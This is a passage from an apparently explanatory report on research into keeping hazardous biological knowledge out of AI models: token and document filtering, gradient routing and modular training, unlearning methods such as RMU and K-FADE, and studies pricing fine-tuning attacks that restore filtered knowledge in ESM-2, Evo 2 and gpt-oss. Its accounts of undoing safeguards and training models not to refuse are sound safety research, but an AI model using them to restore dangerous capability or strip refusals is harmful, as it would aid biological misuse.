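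The absolute drop is small because there was little to remove. After correcting for lucky guesses, the unfiltered model could answer about 11.6% of the questions and the filtered one about 7.7%. By this estimate, the filter removed about a third of a small stock of knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe the models only as medium-sized, and the low starting point makes it hard to predict what the same filter would do to a model that scored 70%. They left to future work how much of the reduction an attacker could reverse by fine-tuning.

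### Filtering words instead of documents

Hazardous text can appear inside otherwise harmless documents. In 2019, Alec Radford and the other researchers who trained GPT-2 on English documents found that it had learned some French from phrases quoted in a few English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) apply this lesson to filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard an entire page to remove one hazardous phrase or keep both.

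They filter individual tokens in two ways. In the first, which they call loss masking, the model still reads a forbidden token as part of the surrounding text, but training ignores how well the model predicted it. In the second, removal, a meaningless placeholder replaces the token, so the model never reads it.

Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a closely related field. Labelling billions of tokens by hand was not feasible, so they started from a tool that breaks down a larger model's activations into features with descriptions such as "references to health and medical information". They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two such features, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions because only the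 context shows whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term.

In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens preserved more biology ability than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical ability. Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and reported their main result as a "compute slowdown". For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering.

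The slowdown compares a filtered model with the unfiltered model that would do equally badly on the forbidden subject. Take its loss on medical text, which is lower the better it predicts that text, and find how much training an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. Then divide:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

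Suppose unfiltered models gave these results (the figures are invented):

| Training compute (units) | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 |

A filtered model trained with 10,000 units has a medical loss of 5.0. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000. If the filtered model's loss were 4.2, the slowdown would be 100. For a slowdown of 7,000, the filtered model would have to match an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 units, which on this curve means a loss of about 5.8.

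Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. In the example, raising the loss from 5.0 to 5.8 multiplies the slowdown by seven. Other tests confirm the effect, though. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the US licensing exam. On users' medical questions that called for written answers, the models trained with token filtering were right at most a tenth as often as the baseline, as judged by another language model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

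Rathi and Radford separately tested how much training an attacker would need, which the slowdown does not measure. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one, using whichever learning rate worked fastest for that model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. Loss masking needed three times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage was therefore much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams studied different subject areas, measured recovery differently and compared filtering with different methods, so the figures can't establish how much better document filtering is than editing a trained model.

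Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. It is uncertain whether that will continue, and Rathi and Radford say that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Mislabelled tokens are a problem even at small scale. When the researchers flipped labels at random, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious. With enough training, the model recovers much of the useful material from what is left, but aggressive filters lowered performance across the board.

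Some researchers worried that a model ignorant of a subject would not recognise it well enough to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused medical and ordinary questions at nearly the same rate. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy for the token-removal model because it only has to separate tokens it has seen from tokens it hasn't. That model could not reliably tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not rely on it to refuse one and discuss the other.

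### Steering knowledge into a removable part

A filter gets no feedback from the model being trained, and the model learns fully from any hazardous document the filter misses. Knowledge localisation tries to limit this damage by concentrating hazardous knowledge in particular weights, which the developer later deletes. Alex Cloud and others introduced the best-known version, gradient routing, in 2024.

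The method works because a training algorithm can ignore any part of the gradient. Split the weights into a removable part, θ_forget, and the rest, θ_retain. For a piece of text *x*, a simplified training step for the rest is:

$$\theta_{\text{retain}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{retain}}-\eta\,m(x)\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{retain}}}\mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here η is the learning rate, 𝓛(x) is the loss on the text, and m(x) is a switch that the developer sets to 0 for text labelled hazardous and to 1 for everything else. When the switch is 0, the text changes only the removable part.

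Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | Which weights make the prediction | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Only the removable part |
| Labelled safe | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for safe text trains the model to work without the removable part, because the model has to predict safe text while that part is switched off. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The original version of gradient routing blocked the signals that flow backwards between units, which also distorted the learning of other weights. SGTM lets those signals flow and discards the unwanted changes just before the weights are updated. In the researchers' tests, it removed more of the target knowledge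 than the original version did and kept more general ability.

The third row of the table covers unlabelled text, which can change every weight. Even so, most of the knowledge in an overlooked document about viruses ends up in the removable part of the network, an effect researchers call absorption. By the time the overlooked document arrives, the labelled documents have already made the removable part good at virology, so its units respond strongly and contribute much of the prediction. Training adjusts the weights that contribute most to a prediction, so the new knowledge is stored with the old.

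Shilov and colleagues checked this on a 64-million-parameter model they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They fed it test sentences with no masking and measured how strongly each sentence pushed the weights in each part of the network to change, relative to the weights' size. Spanish pushed mostly on the removable part and English on the rest. The evidence is weaker for the retained weights, which responded to Spanish only a little less than to English. The researchers suspect that the direction of the pushes matters as well as their size.

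They also measured how much Spanish escaped. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, which was 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leak was therefore:

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

By the same measure, a filter that missed the 144 million tokens would leak 100%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell steadily as the researchers scaled the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The trade-off was that the model was somewhat worse at English than a filtered one.

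Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English, so the more realistic test used Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on the English edition, with biology as the target, and relied on Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels, mistakes included. They compared SGTM with a filter that dropped the biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, SGTM knew less biology than either. It made general learning 5–6% less efficient. Under fine-tuning on biology it matched the strict filter:

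| Method | Steps to regain the unfiltered model's biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

All of this evidence comes from measuring how well the models predict text. They were too small for WMDP to give useful results, and biology made up nearly 4% of the training tokens, probably a far larger share than hazardous material would.

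### One model with switches

A developer that filters biology out of its model cannot offer a vaccine laboratory one that knows the subject. Training one model with biology and one without would solve this, but the cost multiplies with each subject handled this way. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues), published in July 2026 by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, adapts gradient routing so that one training run produces all the versions.

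Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra units to each layer for every sensitive subject. The output of that part of the layer is:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

E_1 is the ordinary core, which is always on, and E_2 to E_N are the modules, one per subject. m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from only a share of it, which the developer sets. In the main experiment, the core learned from half of the sensitive batches. A higher share makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but the model also keeps more virology knowledge when the module is off. During training on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes turned on so that the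 core works well with or without the modules.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of the slowdown. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model does as well on a subject as the ordinary model did halfway through training. Their first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules that could be switched on or off. With the module for alien encounters on, the ratio for those stories was 0.99, the same as for a model trained with them. For deadlines and time limits, a topic the models were meant to lack, the ratio was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Neither number is near zero, presumably because a model that has read thousands of other children's stories can already predict most of a story about a deadline. Training on one field of biology would probably help a model at least as much with neighbouring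 fields.

They then trained a model of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialist code. Averaged over five configurations, GRAM removed the chosen subjects nearly as well as filtering did, and it resisted fine-tuning on the missing material about as well. When an unlearning method was applied after training instead, fine-tuning brought the model almost back to the ordinary model's level.

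Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. They say this represents a limited adversary, and that with much more data even a filtered model should partly recover.

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data along with model size and holding the sensitive text at 1% of the general text. General ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. On virology, the gap between the ordinary model and GRAM with its module deleted widened as the models grew, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models regained a smaller part of the gap when fine-tuned.

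That is encouraging, with two reservations. First, the measure is relative. The bigger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones after deletion, and a person planning a biological attack cares about what the model can do, not how far it lags behind a related model. Second, the attack on the models stayed the same size while the training data grew, so some of the larger models' added resistance may come from facing a proportionally smaller attack.

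A simpler method matched GRAM in the main tests. The researchers trained a model on filtered data and then fine-tuned a small set of extra weights for each subject, a technique called LoRA. GRAM was better when several modules were on together, which matters because four modules give sixteen possible models. It was also better when labels were missing. When the researchers hid the labels on half of the data, far less of the unlabelled material remained after deletion with GRAM than with filtering or LoRA. But they hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document, such as those with unusual phrasing or in other languages. The module might then not learn from the labelled text to attract those documents. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot, and say that Anthropic has not applied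 the method to its production models.

### OpenAI's contrary result

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, has contrasted these positive results with a negative one from OpenAI. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper on the risks of gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. They say that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology-related datasets.

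To see whether this had worked, the researchers compared the larger, 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose training did not include the halving. The two models did about equally well on general science and mathematics tests. The researchers trained both not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide their knowledge, and expected o4-mini to do better in biology. It didn't, and they concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. They add that the lack of effect may have a benefit, since an attacker might not gain much by feeding the model the biology it had missed.

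| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" size | 120 billion parameters |
| What the developer removed | Every document the filter flagged, about 8–9% of the data | Documents above a harmfulness threshold | About half of several biology datasets, plus flagged harmful text |
| Compared with | The same model without the filter | The same model without the filter | A different model |
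| Result | Near chance on the harder version of WMDP biology | 33.7% to 30.8% on WMDP | No visible effect on biology tests |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI reduced the biology text while the others tried to eliminate their target. Halving a subject's text should only slightly reduce a model's performance, because loss falls slowly as data grows. In the invented figures above, halving the compute raises the loss by only about 6%. Most facts worth knowing appear in more than one document, so half of the documents still contain most of the facts.

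The comparison is loose because Wallace and colleagues did not train a second gpt-oss without the reduction, and o4-mini may differ in size, data and training in ways that OpenAI has not published. The two models' matching scores in general science and mathematics make them only roughly comparable. The choice of tests may also matter. OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and troubleshooting failed experiments, and a strong reasoning model can sometimes work out the answers from general biology. WMDP mostly tests recall, which a filter can most directly reduce.

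None of this shows that thorough filtering would have worked on gpt-oss. The matched experiments that favour filtering and localisation stop at about 7 billion parameters, and their trends can't be reliably extrapolated to a model of 120 billion. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. OpenAI's comparison is a rare public test on a model that people use, but a matched pair of models at that size would be more convincing than either side's evidence so far.

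## How much resistance to fine-tuning is enough?

Anyone who can change a model's weights can teach it new material, including material the developer filtered out. No safeguard inside the weights is permanent, so a safeguard's value depends on how much computing, suitable training data and skill an attacker needs to undo it. If a company hosts the model, the attacker also risks getting caught.

The attacker may be able to get the knowledge elsewhere. Call the cost of restoring it C_restore, and the cost of the cheapest alternative, such as another model or a library of papers, C_other. Someone choosing sensibly pays the smaller amount:

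$$\text{cost to the attacker}=\min\left(C_{\text{restore}},\;C_{\text{other}}\right)$$

A filter that costs $10,000 to undo offers no protection if an unfiltered model of similar ability is free to download.

Both costs depend on who is attacking. Five people cover most of the range:

| Person | What they can do to the model | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a chat account | Send prompts | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
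| A customer of a fine-tuning service | Send prompts and training data | The company runs the training and can change the result |
| A novice with downloaded weights | Anything | Little skill and a small budget |
| A funded team with downloaded weights | Anything | Cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch |
| A thief of closed weights | Anything | Has to steal the weights first |

### When the company keeps the weights

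Someone with only a chat account cannot fine-tune the model, so its resistance to fine-tuning does not affect them. They can try to extract the removed knowledge only through prompts, which worked on some unlearned models but not on others. Even imperfect removal can help against these users, because it still works when a jailbreak has gotten past the model's refusals.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can undo unlearning, even by accident, without holding the model's weights. They upload examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how fine-tuning affects versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with three different methods. The researchers trained each version for 200 steps of eight examples. Wikipedia text was enough to return the models unlearned with RMU and another earlier method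 to their original scores on WMDP biology. The paper's own method, K-FADE, held up better against Wikipedia text but not against biology papers.

K-FADE changes the weights in a few large steps of this form:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,G^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

The gradient ∇𝓛_F points in the direction that makes text from the forget set less likely, and η sets the size of the step. The matrix G measures how much the model's answers on the retain set change when the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the parts of the step that would disturb those answers. Eight such steps, four on biology and four on cybersecurity, cut the biology score from 64.3% to 30.1%, while MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

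The company can store the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it to any model that a customer has fine-tuned:

$$\theta_{\text{served}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+\left(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

This takes one addition per weight, so the company could do it after every fine-tuning job. In the tests by McKinney and colleagues, it lowered the biology score again, even for models trained on part of the forget set. It worked better with K-FADE than with the other two methods.

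The repair recovers only some of the original effect, and the attack was short. A customer who expected the company to reapply the update could upload much more data, or try to teach the model in a way that survives the update. But the company can also inspect the uploaded text, test the fine-tuned model on hazardous questions and refuse to serve it. These checks are probably even more useful for a model pretrained on filtered data, since the customer would have to upload a large amount of hazardous text and could not pass it off as Wikipedia articles.

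None of this protects an open-weight model. Someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them will not then add the company's update, and McKinney and colleagues say their method does not defend against such users.

### The price of one run against a filtered model

Filtering the pretraining data has held up longest against people who have the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which sounds like a serious obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put a price on it. As they read the original paper, the 17 hours on two chips covered four separate attacks, so each took:

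$$\frac{17\times 2}{4}=8.5\ \text{chip-hours}$$

They round this up to 10 chip-hours and assume a rental price of $5 per chip-hour, for a total of about $50. Even if a single attack had needed both chips for the full 17 hours, it would have cost only $170.

The $50 attack may not fully succeed, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked still trailed the unfiltered one at the end. Closing that gap would cost more, and the higher learning rates that Rosati and colleagues tried could make the attack cheaper, but the amount is small either way.

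### The ESM-2 experiment

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published a study of how this price changes as models grow. They used protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from ordinary text. These models are trained to predict amino acids that have been hidden in a sequence. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or which parts of it touch when it folds. Developers usually release them with open weights.

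The researchers followed the design of a widely used family called ESM-2 and trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each size had an unfiltered version and several filtered ones. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and any close relatives in other organisms, which came to 4.77% of almost 50 million sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%. (They did not train the 3-billion model with the two narrowest filters.)

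The filters mainly affected viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the model's average loss on viral proteins by 0.161, while its loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The researchers scored mutation predictions by how well the model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Increasing the unfiltered model's size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised its score on viral proteins by 0.196. The same increase raised the score of a model trained without viral proteins by only 0.071, though that model improved as much as the unfiltered one on non-viral proteins.

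Among the viral families with enough test sequences, retroviruses accounted for roughly 77% of the damage to the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in viral proteins. The unfiltered models had learned this family best. Filtering hardly changed the ability to predict mutations in the family that includes influenza. Filtering has little effect on families that a model would have learned poorly anyway, so a large average effect may hide small effects on the viruses that worry biosecurity researchers most.

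The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, using up to 1.31 billion tokens. They counted an ability as recovered once the model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The 3-billion model took longest to recover its ability to fill in viral proteins. It needed between 3,000 and 5,000 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens.

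Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The lower end of the range is therefore:

$$6\times(3\times10^{9})\times(0.79\times10^{9})\approx 14\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

The upper end is about 24 × 10¹⁸. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do at most 989 × 10¹² operations per second at the precision the researchers used. They assumed that fine-tuning achieves 34% of this, which gives:

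$$\frac{14\times10^{18}}{0.34\times(989\times10^{12})\times3{,}600}\approx 12\ \text{hours}$$

The upper end works out at 20 hours. At $4 per hour, recovery costs between $47 and $79. Converting the researchers' other figures at the same rate gives:

| Parameters | Filling in viral proteins | Predicting the effects of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
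| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The middle column covers mainly viruses that infect bacteria, plus unclassified ones. The 650-million-parameter model recovered faster on proteins from viruses that appear on biosecurity control lists, for $4–6.

By the same arithmetic, training the 3-billion model from scratch on its 315 billion tokens would cost about $19,000, so restoring the missing ability takes less than half a percent of the computing used in the original training. Restoring it also does little harm to the model. In the 650-million-parameter model, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by at most 0.026.

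The cost of recovery rises with model size, partly because each token costs more to process in a larger model and partly because larger models needed more tokens to catch up. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite for their language models, where the share of training data needed for recovery did not grow with model size. If a 300-billion-parameter model needed the same number of tokens as the 3-billion protein model, the run would cost about $4,700–7,900. This is a guess that extrapolates across a hundredfold difference in size and from proteins to language, so it shows only the rough scale. Maiwald and colleagues say the cost could plausibly become a real obstacle for much larger models.

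They also note that cheaper attacks may exist and that they trained only one model of each kind, so small differences between sizes are uncertain. Their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, and nobody knows how to convert a score on them into a risk of harm.

### Evo 2, a filtered model that people can download

Evo 2's developers trained the model on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Two teams tested whether fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter version could undo the effect of this omission.

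Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Evo 2 on several species in a group of related viruses and tested it on a species they had held back. After 50 steps, the model predicted that species' DNA about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. The fine-tuning took 0.72 hours on one H100, or about $3 at the rate above. An attacker may therefore not need data on the exact virus that interests them.

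The shortcut has limits. When the researchers held back a whole genus, a broader group than a species, 1,000 fine-tuning steps improved the predictions for one family of viruses by about 20%, but they were still worse than the predictions for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

For mutations, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning raised Evo 2's score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of protein models trained on unfiltered data. This took 28.9 hours and cost about $116. Wei and colleagues also reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, by training a simple probe on a few thousand laboratory measurements to read predictions from Evo 2's activations. They concluded that the model already had the knowledge despite the filter.

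However, some of the probe's success came from the labelled examples it was trained on. A probe on Llama 3.1, a text model not trained on DNA, scored about 0.10 on the same test. The difference between the two scores is better evidence of what Evo 2 knows than its full score of 0.159. Wei, Siegel and Henderson add in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a score of around 0.2 is "far too low for reliable malicious use".

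In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, which is about 4 for a model that guesses at random among DNA's four letters and falls as predictions improve. Perplexity dropped from 3.84 to 2.16 on the viruses in the training set. On 12 viruses the model had not seen, it dropped only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not significantly better than the result for a control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria.

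The team also asked the model which mutations help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies, although it had not trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59. EVEscape, a specialised tool that other researchers had already published, scored 0.8. For this task an attacker would do better to use EVEscape than to fine-tune Evo 2, so C_other is already low and the filter on Evo 2 adds no protection.

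Neither team had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare with, so they couldn't measure how much ability the filter had removed or what share of it fine-tuning restored. The ESM-2 study is the stronger evidence because it used matched pairs.

### Does a cheap run make the safeguard weak?

These numbers could mean that filtering is barely a safeguard for open-weight models. Almost anyone can spend $79, and anyone who succeeds can upload the restored model for everyone else. The next attacker then needs no data, skill or money for training. This already happens with refusals. Wallace and colleagues point out that many open models have "uncensored" versions that anyone can download.

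The other reading is that the price leaves out the hard part. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the work of finding and preparing data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are in public databases. They warn that some attackers cannot fine-tune a language model at all, and that their $50 estimate for *Deep Ignorance* assumes a suitable dataset is at hand. *Deep Ignorance* had one ready, but a real attacker would have to assemble one.

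The ESM-2 results partly support this second reading. A narrow filter at 650 million parameters mostly affected the virus families it removed, so the models seem to need data from a family to do well on it. Restricting access to data on a few dangerous families might then raise the cost much more than computing does. But data that the filter allows can restore part of the ability. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the training closed 33% of the gap.

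For a novice working alone, the second reading is more convincing, because filtering adds a real obstacle and unlearning adds almost none. A novice could undo unlearning with a few examples of ordinary text and a fine-tuning script, which another AI model could help write. Undoing filtering takes thousands of relevant documents and some way to tell whether the training worked. Even then, a model that can recite facts about viruses may not help with bench work, where the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial mostly failed.

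That obstacle disappears if somebody posts a copy with the knowledge restored, so the disagreement is largely about whether anyone would. People have many harmless reasons to remove refusals from a model and fewer to teach it about biological weapons. But Wallace and colleagues observe that harmless training in science or cybersecurity can also produce dangerous ability. A virologist who wants a useful assistant could fine-tune a filtered model on virology papers and share it without bad intent. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

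### A funded team and a thief

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested it as a funded team might. They assumed the team had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. At $79 a run, a million dollars would pay for more than 12,000 runs, so the cost of computing would not deter such a team.

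In their attack, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it to use a web browser and solve biology problems, with data that included public question sets, OpenAI's own datasets, and protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They note that building some of these datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, which supports the view that data and skill are barriers for some attackers.

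A funded team was limited more by the model's overall ability than by any missing knowledge. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of tacit knowledge but lower on the company's other biology tests, and it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Those comparisons date from August 2025, and later open models are stronger. A more thorough filter than OpenAI's would force a funded team to gather the missing papers, which a team able to build its own datasets could do.

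Someone who steals closed weights is in much the same position. Anyone able to break into a leading AI company probably has the skill to fine-tune a model or can hire someone who does. Removal might still delay the thief, but how long depends on what else is on the servers. If the company unlearned hazardous knowledge from a finished model, it may have kept the original for approved researchers, and the thief could take that instead. A company that stores the K-FADE update for reuse has the same problem, because subtracting the update from the unlearned weights restores the original. A company using the modular models of Roland and colleagues would also have to store the sensitive modules somewhere. A company that only ever trained a filtered model has no unfiltered copy for the thief to take.

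### What open-weight developers filter

OpenAI is the clearest example among makers of language models. It screened the pretraining data for its open-weight release with the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model, according to the release's model card, *gpt oss*.

Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering of dual-use material as widespread, citing the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, as well as Dolma, an open collection of training text. They do not say what each developer removed, so their examples don't establish that all three filtered out hazardous biology. They cite none of the leading Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, though their developers may also filter.

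Developers of biological models, including Evo 2, have been more specific. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed from its training data sequences unique to viruses and sequences on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins, according to Black and colleagues.

Stella Biderman told Goldman that large language model companies say little about their pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. Without details of a developer's filter, outsiders can't estimate how hard it would be to undo.

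They can estimate C_other, as Wallace and colleagues did before the release of gpt-oss. They compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and found that on most of their biology tests another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without a browser. Attackers could download one of those models instead, so even a durable filter on gpt-oss would have protected the public only against whatever gpt-oss could do better. The same limit applies to any developer who filters while competitors release similarly capable open models without filtering.

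## Can dangerous knowledge be separated from useful knowledge?

Before a developer can filter, unlearn or localise anything, someone has to decide what the model should lose. That decision assumes a boundary between dangerous knowledge and the useful knowledge around it. How safe the assumption is depends on the kind of knowledge:

- An isolated fact, such as the date of an event, fits in one sentence, and little else depends on it.
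- Specialist know-how, such as how to grow a particular virus and work out why the last attempt failed, combines facts, procedures and judgement. Few people have it, and it rests on ordinary biology.
- A general skill, such as programming, comes into nearly every task of its type, and a model acquires it from an enormous range of text.

Barez and colleagues rank the difficulty in much the same order. They think removing the effect of known documents is relatively easy, and removing knowledge that many documents share is harder. The hardest target is an ability that comes from combining several basic skills, because no particular document taught it. They call facts and patterns "knowledge" and what a model can do by combining them "capabilities", and they argue that safety work has to prevent dangerous capabilities.

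### Isolated facts

Even a small number of facts is hard to remove cleanly. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models forget 25 facts on each of four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They asked for each fact directly, in reverse (which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?) and indirectly, without naming the shuttle. A fact counted as forgotten only if no phrasing drew it out. They also asked about things the models should still know, such as the shuttle's earlier flights, other accidents, and the Challenger Deep, which shares only the name.

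The researchers first used simple training data, made up of direct questions about the disaster and questions on related topics that the model should keep. They tested six unlearning methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After three of them, the model still gave at least 92% of the facts when the question was phrased in some way. The methods also damaged related knowledge. The original model correctly answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster, while the unlearned versions answered between 0% and 16%. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", most of the unlearned models gave a wrong answer or gibberish. Five of the six did about as well as before on general knowledge, so a broad test would have missed most of the damage.

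The researchers then wrote training data that marked the boundary more closely, adding reverse questions and harmless questions that resembled the forbidden ones in form or vocabulary. The table shows results for four of the methods. JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to decline.

| Method | Facts still revealed, simple data | Facts still revealed, detailed data | Other questions right, simple data | Other questions right, detailed data |
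|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

These scores measure the models' answers, and the facts may still be in the weights. The result is still encouraging for drawing a boundary, because someone who can list the facts to remove can also write questions about closely related facts. The boundary is harder to draw in hazardous biology. Li and colleagues found that unlearning worked less well when they used ordinary biology as the retain set.

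### Harmless parts and harmful wholes

Barez and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry cannot be cleanly separated from useful knowledge. A harmful ability draws on many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from several fields, and developers will keep most of them because they are harmless and widely useful. A model that is good at combining knowledge can then reconstruct the ability or find a way around the missing pieces. For instance, if developers remove a model's knowledge of how to make one dangerous chemical, it might still work out how to make another harmful substance from different materials.

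A developer could also remove the harmless knowledge from which a model might work out something dangerous, but would soon be removing whole subjects. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that deleting all high school chemistry for this reason would probably go too far.

The argument is a prediction that Barez and colleagues did not test experimentally. Much depends on whether the dangerous knowledge includes anything missing from its harmless parts, and sometimes it does. For example, researchers need experiments to find out which changes make a particular virus spread more easily, and a cell biology textbook does not contain the answer. If a developer removes the papers that report such results, the remaining biology texts won't spell them out, although a strong enough model might work some of them out.

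Some of the knowledge an attacker needs is ordinary biology. Two of the three central tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial were growing cells and assembling DNA, which biologists do every day for harmless reasons. A filter that spares ordinary biology will leave a model able to advise on those tasks, and much of misuse researchers' worry about novices is that models will help them troubleshoot such work. Filtering can therefore keep specialist results from an attacker, but it can't do much about help with basic laboratory work.

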